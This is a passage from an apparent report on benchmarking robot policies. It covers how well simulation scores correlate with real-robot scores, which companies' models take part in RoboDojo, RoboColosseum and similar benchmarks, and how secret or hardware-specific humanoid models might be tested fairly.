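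*RoboDojo* published scores for ten policies in simulation and on real robots. The linear correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.70, and the rank correlation is 0.58. Without π0.5, which scored highest in both settings, the linear correlation falls to 0.47. InternVLA-A1 ranked second on real robots but eighth in simulation. The simulated and real tasks differ, so these correlations also reflect the choice of tasks.

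The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, gives a linear correlation of 0.84 between scores in the company's own simulation and scores on real robots, which means the simulated scores account for about 71% of the variation in the real ones. The company's engineers had adjusted the simulated arms until their movements matched those of the real arms to within millimetres under the same commands.

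The *X2Real Technical Report* describes that correlation as a result for one model trained only on real data, which suggests that it compares the model's scores across tasks. If so, the simulation predicts well which tasks will be hard for that model. A buyer choosing between two companies' models would need to know whether the simulation also ranks different models correctly.

Jangir and colleagues checked their simulation against reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but it is far too little evidence to validate a ranking based on thousands of comparisons.

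Simulated scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. The AI Index reported 89.4% on RLBench and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, and results from newer simulations vary widely too. In *RoboDojo*, the best policy reached 8.8%, while expert human operators reached 76%. In the *X2Real Technical Report*, the best of four policies succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

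Scores are high partly because developers often train and test a policy in the same simulated rooms. Jangir and colleagues criticize several benchmarks for this, including RLBench. On one group of *RoboDojo* tasks, the policy with the best overall average scored 22 out of 100 in standard scenes but 1.6 after the testers changed the objects, lighting, background and clutter. A company that quotes a simulated success rate should therefore name the benchmark and explain how the test scenes differed from the training scenes.

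### Which companies take part

The table covers six benchmarks whose developers have published results. Its last column concerns the models that control the robots, not the robots themselves.

| Benchmark | How a model gets in | Who ran the published trials | Robots | Models from Figure, Tesla, 1X or Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboColosseum | Testers select compatible models; academic partners share 10,000 free hours | Full-time operators | Three kinds of arm, Unitree G1 | None |
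| *RoboDojo* | Developers connect their own server; verified results require releasing the model and code | The benchmark's team | Three kinds of two-armed table robot | None |
| *RoboArena* | Testers select publicly available models | Evaluators at seven institutions | Franka arm | None |
| *Humanoid Everyday* | Researchers connect their own server | The benchmark's team | Unitree G1 and H1 | None |
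| *HUMANO* | Testers select and adapt models | The benchmark's team | Simulated humanoid; real G1 for four tasks | None |
| *RobotArena ∞* | Testers select open models | The benchmark's team, with the public judging videos | Simulated arms | None |

None of these benchmarks has tested a model from Figure, Tesla, 1X or Unitree. Three of them use Unitree's robots, but the robots run policies from other organisations. The results are therefore not evidence for or against Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes or Musk's claims about Optimus.

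The companies that appear in these benchmarks are mostly those that let outsiders use their models. Nvidia's GR00T and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 are both in RoboColosseum, *RoboDojo*, *Humanoid Everyday* and *HUMANO*. Even these results don't reflect the companies' latest work. When operators tested π0.5 in the autumn of 2026, the model was about 17 months old, and Physical Intelligence had already published π0.7. The low scores may therefore understate what the best unreleased models can do.

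Unitree is absent for a different reason, since it has released a whole-body model, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, and its code. Fu and colleagues cite the model but don't test it. It may have come out too late or been hard to connect to their shared controller. Testers could probably include it without the company's help, unlike Optimus or Figure 03.

### Could the missing companies be tested?

Cost is a real obstacle for universities, because robots break and someone has to supervise every attempt and reset the room. It is a weaker excuse for a large company like Figure, which ran 840 attempts to test Helix 2.5 and its comparison policy, more than four times as many as *RoboDojo* requires for one policy on real robots. Letting outsiders run some of those attempts would have cost little more.

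Companies may also want to keep their models secret. Such models can still be tested, as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 all took part in RoboColosseum through their makers' servers. But testers who send camera images to a company's server can't see whether the reply comes from a model or a person with a controller, or whether the company adjusts the model between attempts.

*RoboDojo* deals with this by requiring developers to release the model and code before it lists a result as verified. Few humanoid makers are likely to accept that. As a compromise, the model could run on a locked, offline computer beside the robot while an outsider watches. This would let testers rule out remote control while the company keeps its model and code private.

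Differences in hardware are a more serious problem. Figure trained Helix for its own robots, whose hands have cameras and touch sensors that a G1 with simple grippers lacks. To enter *HUMANO* under the standard rules, Figure would also have to replace its balance network with the shared controller. A poor result might show only that Helix doesn't work well on another company's robot.

A good result on one robot would not guarantee a good result on another. Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely the rankings of five models agreed across four kinds of robot and found a score of 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The robots also had different tasks, so differences between their bodies may not be the only cause, but the result is a reason to test each company's model on the robot it plans to sell.

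Outsiders could set the tasks and let each company bring its own robot, as the organisers of Beijing's half marathons do. Such a test can't separate the quality of the policy from that of the hands or motors, but customers buy them all together, so the combined result is more useful. Holson's challenge was similar, but companies filmed their own attempts. That was its main weakness, and having an outsider run the trials would fix it.

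Once a benchmark becomes important, developers have a reason to train for it. They can collect demonstrations of the exact tasks or adjust a policy until it works with the published arrangement of objects. *RoboDojo* therefore also tests policies on hidden arrangements. X Square Robot records its training demonstrations in a simulated green-screen booth and keeps the test scenes separate. The open track of RoboColosseum goes furthest by using a new task for every comparison.

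Constantly changing the tasks makes progress harder to measure, unless testers also run an old model on each fresh set.
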